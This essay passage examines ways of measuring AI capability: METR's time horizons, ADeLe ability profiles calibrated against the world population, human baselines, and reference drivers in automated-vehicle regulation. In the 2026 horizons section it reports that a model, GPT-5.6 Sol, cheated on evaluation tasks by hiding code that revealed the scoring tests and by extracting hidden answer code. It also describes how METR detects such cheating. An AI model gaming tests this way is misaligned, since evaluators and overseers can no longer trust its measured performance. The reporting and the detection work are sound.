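The contractors' unfamiliarity with the work has the opposite effect. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own software and compared their times with those of the people who maintain the code. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes. On the four problems with times for both groups, contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long.

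The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. For a company that wants to give an agent work on its own code, a five-hour horizon might therefore mean tasks that take its employees between 17 minutes and an hour. Four problems are not enough to make this conversion reliable, but the difference is large enough to matter.

The contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, while the agents knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code. One job was to write simple comments in ten files. Maintainers needed less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half, but the agents failed all 30 attempts.

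When METR applied its method to the contractors themselves, their 50% horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up on a difficult task and start another.

### From 50% to 99%

Succeeding on half of all attempts is a low standard for most work. On the original tasks, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points determine the curve relating success rate to task length. Each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by a third, which gives the following lengths.

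| Success rate | Task length | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | METR's fitted curve |
| 80% | 27 min | METR's fitted curve |
| 90% | 7 min | Extrapolation |
| 95% | 2 min | Extrapolation |
| 99% | 7 seconds | Extrapolation |

The last figure, for what Opus 4.5 can do 99% of the time, is extrapolated rather than measured. It assumes that the curve keeps its shape far from the 50% point, and small errors grow with distance from that point. The 99% horizon would be about 25 seconds if the 80% horizon were 40 minutes instead of 27, and about one second if the 80% horizon were 15 minutes.

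A comparison with an older model also casts doubt on the extrapolation. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum notes, lists METR's horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The same extrapolation gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of 29 seconds, four times that of Opus 4.5. It is hard to believe that the newer model, with twice the 50% horizon, is so much less reliable on trivial tasks.

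A model's 50% horizon can also fall when its results improve. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) describes what happens if someone edits the results so that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, passes every short task it failed. Its 50% horizon falls by about a quarter because the curve becomes steeper, while its 80% horizon rises.

Actually measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks. Showing a failure rate below about 1% takes 300 passes in a row, and METR's enlarged set has only 228 tasks of all lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes, since one broken task in a hundred would keep a perfect agent from scoring above 99%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results, gives similar reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon.

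METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%, which have similar long-term trends. That may be true over several years, but it is a poor guide to any particular model. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes.

The extrapolation shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to how long an agent can be left unattended. METR (2026) warned, in a note on the method's limitations, that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent with a five-hour horizon is five times as fast as a person, it can attempt eight tasks in an eight-hour night that would each take a person five hours, and it will get about four of them wrong.

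GPT-5's failures are concentrated in certain tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could in principle delegate only the first group, but it would need more evidence than METR's usual six attempts per task. An agent with a true success rate of 61% on a task has about a 5% chance of passing six times in a row.

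A 50% success rate can be useful if somebody checks the work. Delegating a job saves time when the agent's success rate is higher than the time it takes to check the result divided by the time it would take a person to do the job. In METR's experiment on its own code, maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to review a solution. For a five-minute repair, the agent would have to succeed more than 70% of the time. For a two-hour job that takes ten minutes to review, a 9% success rate is enough.

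This calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every failure. Maintainers were probably the better reviewers, since their scores for the same solutions correlated at 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors. An organisation that replaces its maintainers with agents would lose the people best able to check the agents' work, much as in Bainbridge's control rooms.

### Horizons in 2026

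In January 2026, METR released a second version of its tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The table gives 50% horizons from this version.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h |
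| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 5–66 h |

The values for the first four models predate a correction that METR (2026) made in March, which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The choice of tasks mattered more, since the new version of the task suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of a GPT-4 model from November 2023 by 57%. By METR's January figures, the longest horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024.

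The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. He explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence of where it starts to fail, and he quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

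Adding longer tasks is expensive. The January version has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. Timing three people on a 40-hour task would cost about $17,000 at $144 an hour, the rate Kwa and colleagues use for a software engineer at Google. Some of the attempts would also fail.

Estimates are a risky substitute for measured times. In another set of programming problems, experts had judged that certain repairs would take less than 15 minutes. Four of these took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The experts had assumed some familiarity with the code, which may explain much of the difference, but anyone estimating the length of a week-long project also has to assume how much the person doing it already knows.

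In June 2026, cheating became a bigger problem than the shortage of tasks. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The 50% horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

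- As failures, which is METR's usual practice: 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40.
- Left out altogether: 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
- As successes: more than 270 hours.

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It concluded, based partly on other test results from OpenAI, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

As with failures on exams, the right score depends on the decision it will be used for. A program that passes the tests by reading them may be useless to a company, but the model might have been able to do the task without reading them.

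The range from 11 to 270 hours also shows how much the result depends on how the work is checked. METR searches for cheating with language models and keywords, and people then review the suspicious attempts. A company that accepts an agent's code whenever it passes the automatic tests has no such protection. A company that uses reviewers could test them by planting some programs that cheat to pass the tests.

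METR published another update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), citing a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new task set includes much longer tasks, and their human times are again estimates. If the one-week figure is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, Astra would still fail about half of the tasks of that length.

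### Many kinds of difficulty in one number

Time horizons have advantages over exam scores. Managers know roughly what an hour of work is, but not what a point on a benchmark means. The same scale covers GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and models that complete tasks of several hours. A test score can't go above 100%, but a time horizon has no upper limit in principle, because there is always a longer task. An AI that could do everything an expert can would have an infinite horizon.

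Measuring tasks by working time reduces everything that makes them hard to one number. A task can take eight hours because it needs one brilliant idea, or because it has many routine steps that depend on one another. METR excludes tasks that someone could split into independent parts, so solving a thousand one-hour maths problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task. But tasks of equal length can still differ greatly in how hard they are for agents.

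Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for 26 AI systems, using METR's 228 tasks. He estimated the shape of this relationship from the data instead of assuming a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Outside that range, the relationship was close to a straight line. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

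Human time, like the difficulty ratings in the earlier studies, separates the extremes well but is a poor way to choose among programming jobs that take a few minutes. The flat region also makes the 99% figure for Opus 4.5 more doubtful, because the figure was extrapolated through that region.

The curve can also fit an individual model's results badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet originally had a 50% horizon of just under an hour, but *How to game the METR plot* points out that the model completed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. The model failed all of the tasks between two and four hours, which lowered the curve. There were only 14 tasks between one and four hours, so a few failures had a large effect.

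The tasks are also cleaner than most real work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, they involve no colleagues or competitors, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources and mistakes that can't be undone. Each additional kind reduced success by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. The average task had 3.2 kinds and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. An agent that completes 80% of typical tasks of a certain length might therefore complete only about 40% of the messiest ones in the set.

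METR replies that progress has been just as fast on messy tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, the success rate on tasks of less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points for both messier and cleaner tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating computers through a screen. METR found similar growth in these areas but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

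This is a good defence of the trend, because even if every horizon were twice as long as it should be, a forecast of when agents will complete month-long tasks would be wrong by only one doubling, or about seven months at the original rate. But an overseer deciding today whether an agent may change a customer database needs the agent's success rate on that kind of work. For that decision, an error of a factor of two matters a great deal, and the error may be much larger. A profile of separate abilities would reveal some of the differences in an agent's performance between kinds of work.

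### Whether capability has a unit

Even with better tasks, it would be unclear what the hours measure. Lewis argues that there is no good y-axis for plotting capability, because nobody has an interval scale for it. Without one, it makes little sense to ask whether AI progress is accelerating or whether one model was a bigger advance than another.

He distinguishes the link between a score and what the test measures from the link between what the test measures and what people care about. Loose links are enough to show who is better. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but both links would have to be almost exact to conclude that the first person is 50% better. They roughly are in sprinting, where a runner who takes twice as long is half as fast. In football, good players tend to run fast, but their speed doesn't show how much better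 they are.

Lewis notes that a model's time horizon doubles with about every 6 percentage points it gains on METR's tasks, so steady gains in the number of tasks passed appear as exponential growth in hours. He suggests that the exponential comes from people rather than from AI, because the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of a task. For example, he could recall a multiplication table in moments but might need weeks to answer a doctoral exam question in maths, yet few people would call the question hundreds of thousands of times harder.

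Lewis then shows what follows if hours are units of capability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes after METR's correction, and Opus 4.6 had 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so this single update would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that this argument may be unfair, given how uncertain the figure for Opus 4.6 is. On the 80% horizon, the gain was only about 40% of Opus 4.5's horizon. But any quantity that keeps doubling will eventually produce the same odd result.

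This is a convincing argument against treating hours as amounts of capability, but the hours are still meaningful. Whether Opus 4.6 completes half of a set of 12-hour tasks is a factual question, whatever capability is. METR mostly defends this narrower claim, since it defines a horizon relative to particular tasks and people.

Other scales have the same problem. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index with a formula similar to the Rasch model. The index has risen in a nearly straight line while time horizons have curved upwards, but Lewis argues that both graphs show essentially the same progress on different axes. The size of the steps on the index depends on the shape of the curve that the formula assumes, and a different shape fits the data about equally well. Even when the Rasch model holds exactly, its equal steps are steps in the odds of answering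 test questions correctly, which may not be equal steps in the ability to do a job.

Lewis also suggests that the apparent acceleration since 2024 may be an effect of METR's mix of tasks. The shortest tasks come from a separate set, and he thinks the longer ones distinguish more sharply between models. Steady progress would then look faster once models had mastered the short tasks. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and the data would also fit a real acceleration.

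He thinks economic measures are the least bad option, because it is clear why people care about them. METR has since proposed one, the expenditure horizon. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR compares what people and an AI agent have to spend to achieve the same improvement. The expenditure horizon is the budget above which people become cheaper than the agent.

METR tried this on a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It calculated, from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates, that each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. Six AI models could then each spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The human cost is very uncertain, and one competition can't represent research in general.

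The new unit counts work that a time horizon leaves out, such as the many ideas that people try without success. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 at first seemed to speed up the training, but their gains were random noise. Because such gains need checking, a company that calculates an expenditure horizon for its own work should include the hours its reviewers spend and the cost of the errors they miss.

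## Ability profiles: scales calibrated on the world population

Ratings, exam scores and time horizons place a machine at one point on one scale. An ability profile gives it a separate score for each capability, so a model can rank high on knowledge and low on spatial reasoning. This suits machines that differ from people in kind, provided each scale measures something stable.

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed 18 such scales. They call the method ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Lexin Zhou also led the 2024 study of easy questions.

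### Grading what a task demands

Each scale has a rubric that describes levels of demand from 0 (the task doesn't need this ability) to 5+, with three example tasks per level. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover other sources of difficulty: how unusual the task is, and its "volume", which reflects how long a competent person would need.

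Unlike a time horizon, the volume scale measures length separately from other kinds of difficulty. A question with ten simple additions requires no more quantitative reasoning than a question with one, but it takes longer and gives more chances for error. ADeLe would rate the longer question higher on volume but the same on quantitative reasoning.

Every question gets a level on each of the 18 scales. In a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The test taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

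GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, assigning 289,944 levels. Five people graded a sample for comparison. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the five people and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their consensus, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

So people and GPT-4o interpret the rubrics similarly, but both could misjudge what is hard for a machine. Either would probably give a low level to finding the word "data" in a Spelling Bee puzzle, but models nearly always failed to find it. A profile allows a machine's strengths to vary between abilities, but still assumes that tasks within one ability get harder for the machine in the order the rubric gives.

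The levels also show what existing tests measure. One set of civil service exam questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also requires considerable knowledge of the applied and social sciences, so a model that fails it may reason well but lack the knowledge. None of the 20 benchmarks both covered a wide range of the abilities it was meant to test and kept other demands low.

### From success curves to a profile

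To measure one ability, the researchers plot a model's success rate against the level of that ability the questions require. At level 3 of logical reasoning, for example, they use only questions with no demand above 3 on any other scale, because a higher demand elsewhere might be what causes a failure. They then fit an S-shaped curve and define the model's ability as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, so a model with an ability of 4 fails about half of the questions at level 4.

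Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that curve. If someone repeated each level 5 question 500 times in the test, the model's average score would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Unlike an estimate from the Rasch model, this ability also wouldn't change if other models took the test.

The top of the scale is less reliable. There were few good questions at level 5, and the strongest models still answered many of them correctly. To make the curves fall, the researchers added an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight. Estimates of abilities above 5 therefore depend heavily on an assumption, as a 99% time horizon does. The strongest of the 15 models tested was OpenAI's o1 from 2024, so many abilities of current models would probably be above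 5.

Comparing a profile with the demands of a task gives a simple prediction. In the preprint of the same study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) use the example of a model with ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

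The profile predicts that the model will fail, because its second ability is two levels too low for the task and a surplus in the third doesn't make up for it. The totals alone would predict an easy success. The profile also shows that the model would probably succeed if someone simplified the task so that its second demand fell to 1.

A small DeepSeek model shows the same pattern with real questions. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. It solved 90.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically demand levels 2, 1 and 0 of those abilities, respectively. It solved only 13.3% of the hard version of OlymMATH, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5, although developers describe both sets as tests of mathematical reasoning.

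### Predicting success on new tasks

For the study's main predictions, the researchers trained a small program for each model to predict its successes from the 18 demand levels and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. These programs don't compare abilities with demands as described above, so the results are better evidence for the demand levels than for the ability profiles.

They compared these programs with two alternatives. One used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings. The other was a Llama model with extra training to predict success from the text of the question.

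The table shows how often each method predicted a higher chance of success for a question the model got right than for one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Questions | Demand levels | Llama with extra training | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 83.9% | 84.0% | 80.5% |
| From new tasks | 81.0% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
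| From new benchmarks | 74.7% | 69.2% | 48.0% |

Success rates predicted from the demand levels were also more accurate on new benchmarks, off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the alternatives. Training is also much faster. Once GPT-4o has graded the questions, a predictor for one model takes about 4 seconds to train on a laptop processor, while the Llama predictor needed 300 hours on a specialised chip.

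On new benchmarks, the predictor based on demand levels loses most of its advantage over the Llama predictor when the model is o1. It scored 82.6% for GPT-4o, against 74.0% for the Llama predictor, but only 71.0% against 70.4% for o1. Like o1, today's leading models reason before they answer, so the o1 result is probably the better guide to how well the method would work for them.

*ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, whose researchers took part in the work, gives a prediction accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, including on unfamiliar tasks. The closest figures in the preprint are 88.2% and 87.0%, but those are for familiar tasks and use the measure in the table, which isn't the share of correct predictions. On new benchmarks, the same measure was about 82% for both models.

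Such predictions could help an overseer choose which answers to check. The o1 model got about 16% of the questions wrong. Suppose an overseer checks the 20% of its answers with the lowest predicted chance of success. If the predictor's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, this check would cover about 62% of the errors on familiar tasks and 42% on new benchmarks, compared with 20% for a random check of the same size. On new benchmarks, the same number of checks would therefore cover about twice as many errors, but more than half would still go unchecked.

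### From levels to shares of humanity

A level 4 in logic and a level 4 in natural science are both demanding, but they needn't be equally rare among people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to make the scales comparable by tying each one to the population of the whole world. They define the level of a question as

level = −log_B(*p*)

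where *p* is the share of the world's people who would answer correctly and *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, each step up means that a tenth as many people would succeed. If 3% of people would succeed, the level is −log₁₀(0.03), or about 1.5. A level 5 question is one that only one person in 100,000 could answer. The original ADeLe scales used a rule of thumb that puts every question half a level higher, so the 3% question would be at level 2.

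ADeLe's rubrics are criterion-referenced, and this step adds everyone alive as a reference population. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that including babies and people with dementia can make "human level" easier for a machine to reach. Employers also rarely need a comparison with the whole population, since a medical question that 3% of humanity can answer may be routine for a nurse.

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so the researchers began with tests that particular groups had taken:

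- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science
- TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for pupils of about 9 to 14
- ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, with one sample of nearly 97,000 people, mostly students and about 75% of them in the United States
- a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a British health study of people aged 40 to 69
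- the questions from the 2024 study of easy questions, with results from 189 people in the United States and Britain.

A language model then estimates how the rest of the world would do. In one PISA question, students had to work out a man's walking speed using a formula that relates the length of his pace to his steps per minute, and 19% got it right. The prompt contains this figure, a description of the students, and an instruction to estimate the percentage of people worldwide who would succeed, considering their age, health, education and how much they have forgotten since school. If the estimate were 6%, the question's level would rise from 0.7 among the students to 1.2 for the world.

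Romero and colleagues compared these estimates with the rubric levels and found that no single base fitted every ability.

| Ability or demand | Estimated base | Reduction in the share of people who succeed, three levels up |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | about 33,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | about 5,000 times |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | about 300 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 130 times |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | about 5 times |
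| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | about 4 times |

If these estimates are even roughly right, an uncalibrated profile is easy to misread, because two equal scores can represent very different positions relative to people. But each base comes from a straight line fitted to at most five points. For understanding other minds, the line even sloped the wrong way, probably because there were too few difficult questions.

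Romero and colleagues also report that the knowledge of current AI exceeds its other abilities, relative to people, but they publish no calibrated scores for AI systems to support this. The bases of the scales make this finding plausible for some abilities. A rise of four levels reduces the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 670 in knowledge but only 9 in quantitative reasoning, so a model that reached the same rubric level in both would have overtaken far more people in knowledge. By the same reasoning, though, attention should be even higher than knowledge, unless models score much lower on attention.

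### Whether a language model can stand in for humanity

The method depends on a language model accurately estimating how billions of people would do on a test they have never taken. To check this, the researchers gave five models the results of one subgroup, such as the men or the pupils of one country, and had them estimate the results of all the test takers, which were already known. The last column of the table shows what happens if one uses no language model and assumes that everyone does as well as the subgroup.

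| Test | Average error of the models | Correlation with the true results | Using the subgroup's own results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3–4 points | 0.92–0.98 | 7 points, 0.95 |
| PISA | 9–11 points | 0.76–0.83 | – |
| TIMSS | 12–16 points | 0.53–0.71 | 13 points, 0.83 |

The models' adjustments reduced the error on ICAR but not on TIMSS overall. On TIMSS, the estimates also matched the true pattern of difficulty less closely than the subgroup's raw results did. The comparison is approximate because the last column averages over groups or countries, but it gives little reason to use a language model for a test like TIMSS.

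The results also varied by country. The correlation averaged 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, and was 0.02 in another that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues argue that the method's unreliability is systematic rather than random, since it gets worse as cultural distance increases. Even if they are right, a scale for the world population also has to work in countries like Egypt and Indonesia.

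Estimating a whole sample from a part of it is also much easier than estimating humanity from a sample of schoolchildren. There are no true results to compare with the world estimates, but the models' estimates can be compared with each other. On TIMSS, the world estimates from DeepSeek v3.1 differed from the pupils' actual results by 9 percentage points on average, while those from the other four models differed by 43 to 45. DeepSeek's estimates must therefore differ from each of the other models' by at least 34 points on average, so the five sets of estimates can't all be close to the truth.

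Errors in percentage points also understate the uncertainty at high levels. An error of 3 points hardly matters for a question that half of humanity can answer. But if the true share is 0.3% and the model estimates 3%, the question is placed a whole level too low. Measuring the strongest AI systems requires questions at these high levels, and school tests contain hardly any.

The calibration is a sensible way to define a common unit, but the numbers are too uncertain to be treated as measurements of the world population's abilities. Researchers could improve the estimates by giving a few hundred graded questions to random samples of adults in several countries, including some where the models did badly.

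### The quality of human baselines

Ordinary comparisons between AI and people also have problems, which Kevin Wei, one of Romero's co-authors, reviewed with another group of researchers in 2025. According to Romero and colleagues' summary of that review, many human baselines rely on small groups of people who were easy to recruit, give people and models different questions, and don't report how uncertain the results are.

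The result of comparing a model with people can depend on how many people were tested and who they were. If 35 out of 50 people pass a test, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so a model that passes 80% of the time may be no better than people in general. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, experts in the relevant field averaged about 70% and the best models scored 85% to 88%, but typical adults would have scored much lower than the experts.

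The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a coarser kind of profile. Its AI capability indicators, published in 2025, rate AI on nine abilities, including language, problem solving and vision. Each ability has five levels, and the highest represents full human equivalence. In the first ratings, the leading systems were at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

Written descriptions of this kind are easier for officials to use than a logarithm. But the levels are ordinal, so a system at level 3 isn't three-fifths of the way to human ability, and level 3 in vision may not be as advanced as level 3 in language. "Human equivalence" also doesn't specify which humans are meant. The ratings depend partly on expert judgement, and the 2025 ratings predate today's best models.

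Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives precise numbers, but they mean little to most people. One way to relate the index to human expertise is to find the score at which models match a group of people on a benchmark, and label that score with the group's level of expertise. Any weakness in the human baseline then also weakens the label. The label is also a poor guide to performance on other tasks, because a single index can't show differences between abilities.

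### What a profile offers an overseer

Zhou and colleagues suggest using the predictions to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, or to reject questions that no model is likely to get right. If one model has an ability of 4 in logic and 2 in law, and another has the reverse, a question that demands level 1 in logic and level 3 in law should go to the second. If the question demands level 5 in law, the system could pass it to a lawyer instead of answering.

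Some of the rejected answers would have been right, so a company would have to set its threshold by comparing the harm of a wrong answer with the cost of a person's time.

A profile could also help a manager choose who should review a risky answer, which a general prediction of risk can't do. If the model's weakest ability for a task is medical knowledge, the reviewer should be a doctor, but if the problem is the length of the document, any careful reader may do. An organisation that tests its oversight by planting errors could plant some for each weak ability and see which kinds its reviewers miss.

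These uses are still proposals, and the evidence for them comes from benchmarks. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) come closest to a workplace application in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, where they argue that predictable failures can matter more than high accuracy.

The researchers built profiles of six AI systems from about 19,500 benchmark questions. To learn what employees' work requires, they asked 410 of them to imagine a "robot helper" for each of their main activities and divide 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. They then combined each system's abilities with these weights into a suitability score.

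The researchers started with 18 capabilities but dropped two because GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash hardly agreed on how much of each a question demanded. They merged the other 16 into eight because difficult questions tended to demand several capabilities at once, making it hard to tell which one a model lacked. Existing benchmarks may therefore support a less detailed profile than the number of rubrics suggests.

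The suitability score also doesn't check whether a system meets the minimum a job requires. If a job weights two capabilities equally, a system with scores of 4 and 4 and another with scores of 16 and 1 both get a suitability of 4, because the method uses a geometric mean. But the second system will fail if the job needs at least 2 on the second capability. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which systems to try out, and compare them to an aptitude test, which doesn't remove the need for a probationary period.

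Even an accurate profile would cover only what a system can do. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been able to do some of the METR tasks on which it cheated. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, a 2026 paper, proposes also measuring propensities, or what a system tends to do.

A company could test the value of a profile fairly easily by giving two groups of reviewers the same model answers and the same number of hours. One group would choose what to check in the usual way, and the other would follow the profile's predictions. If the company already knows which answers are wrong, it can count how many errors each group finds. The test should use the company's own work, since the predictions are weakest on material unlike the benchmarks that produced them.

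## Automated driving: the competent and careful human driver

Driving law compares an automated vehicle with an imaginary "careful and competent" driver. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that this is already the legal benchmark for human drivers in Britain. The standard is stricter than average driving, because most people speed or glance at a phone now and then, and a court can call that careless however common it is.

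A magistrate can apply the "competent and careful" standard by imagining what a sensible driver would have done, but a manufacturer that runs its car through thousands of simulated near-misses needs a model of that driver, with a reaction time and a braking force. Engineers call this model a reference driver, and the choice of model can determine whether a crash counts against the car.

### The human driver in law

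Governments agreed on UN Regulation 157 in a forum hosted by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The regulation, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h. These systems must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An annex uses a simulated competent and careful human driver to separate preventable cases from unpreventable ones. According to the annex, a system may well avoid some collisions that such a driver could not.

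Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the standard to self-driving vehicles generally. Section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to write principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer overall.

Requiring driverless cars to match careful drivers can conflict with making the roads safer. Suppose average drivers have four crashes per million miles, careful drivers have two, and a driverless car has three. Replacing average drivers with the car would make the roads safer, but the car would fail the careful-driver test. A government that rejects it accepts some avoidable crashes for now, but gives manufacturers a stronger incentive to build a better car.

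The government published its draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that ran from 17 June to 9 September. According to BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers, the draft covers vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. The final principles should go to Parliament in 2027.

The UN forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They consist of a new UN Regulation, numbered 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and a parallel technical regulation for countries that don't use the UN's approval system, such as the United States. Governments have six months to object to a new UN Regulation, so number 185 was not yet in force in October 2026.

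The new rules rely less on a single test. Manufacturers must write a safety case, a documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and support it with simulations, track tests and road tests. They must also keep monitoring the vehicles after launch. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the regulations a beginning rather than a final validation of the technology. A safety case can still include a comparison with a reference driver, so the manufacturer's choice of driver matters.

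### One cut-in under Regulation 157

The annex to Regulation 157 describes two reference drivers. When another car moves into the lane just ahead (a cut-in), the driver in performance model 1 responds as follows.

1. The driver notices the other car when its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow down.
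4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The driver brakes only if the cars would otherwise meet within two seconds, and never steers.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). A car ahead in the next lane is doing 20 m/s and drifting towards the automated car's lane at 1 m/s. The gap is 25 metres when the drift passes the 0.375-metre threshold, and it shrinks by 10 metres every second.

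During the first 1.15 seconds the reference driver does nothing, and the gap falls to 13.5 metres. The gap shrinks by another 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and the speed difference falls to 7.7 m/s. Full braking removes that difference over a further 3.9 metres (7.7² / (2 × 7.6)). The cars end up about 4 metres apart, so the collision is preventable and the automated system ought to avoid it.

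If the gap at the threshold is only 18 metres, the reference driver hits the other car at a relative speed of about 24 km/h, so the collision counts as unpreventable.

Under performance model 2, the driver instead starts to react as soon as the other car moves sideways, if the two paths look likely to cross. In the 18-metre case, that happens 0.375 seconds before the threshold, when the gap is still 21.75 metres. After a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, the gap is 14.25 metres. Comfortable braking, at 4 m/s², takes 14.1 metres to remove the speed difference, and the driver can brake at up to 6 m/s² if necessary, so the same collision is preventable under this model.

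The main text of the regulation has its own formula for when a system must avoid a cut-in:

time to collision > speed difference / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

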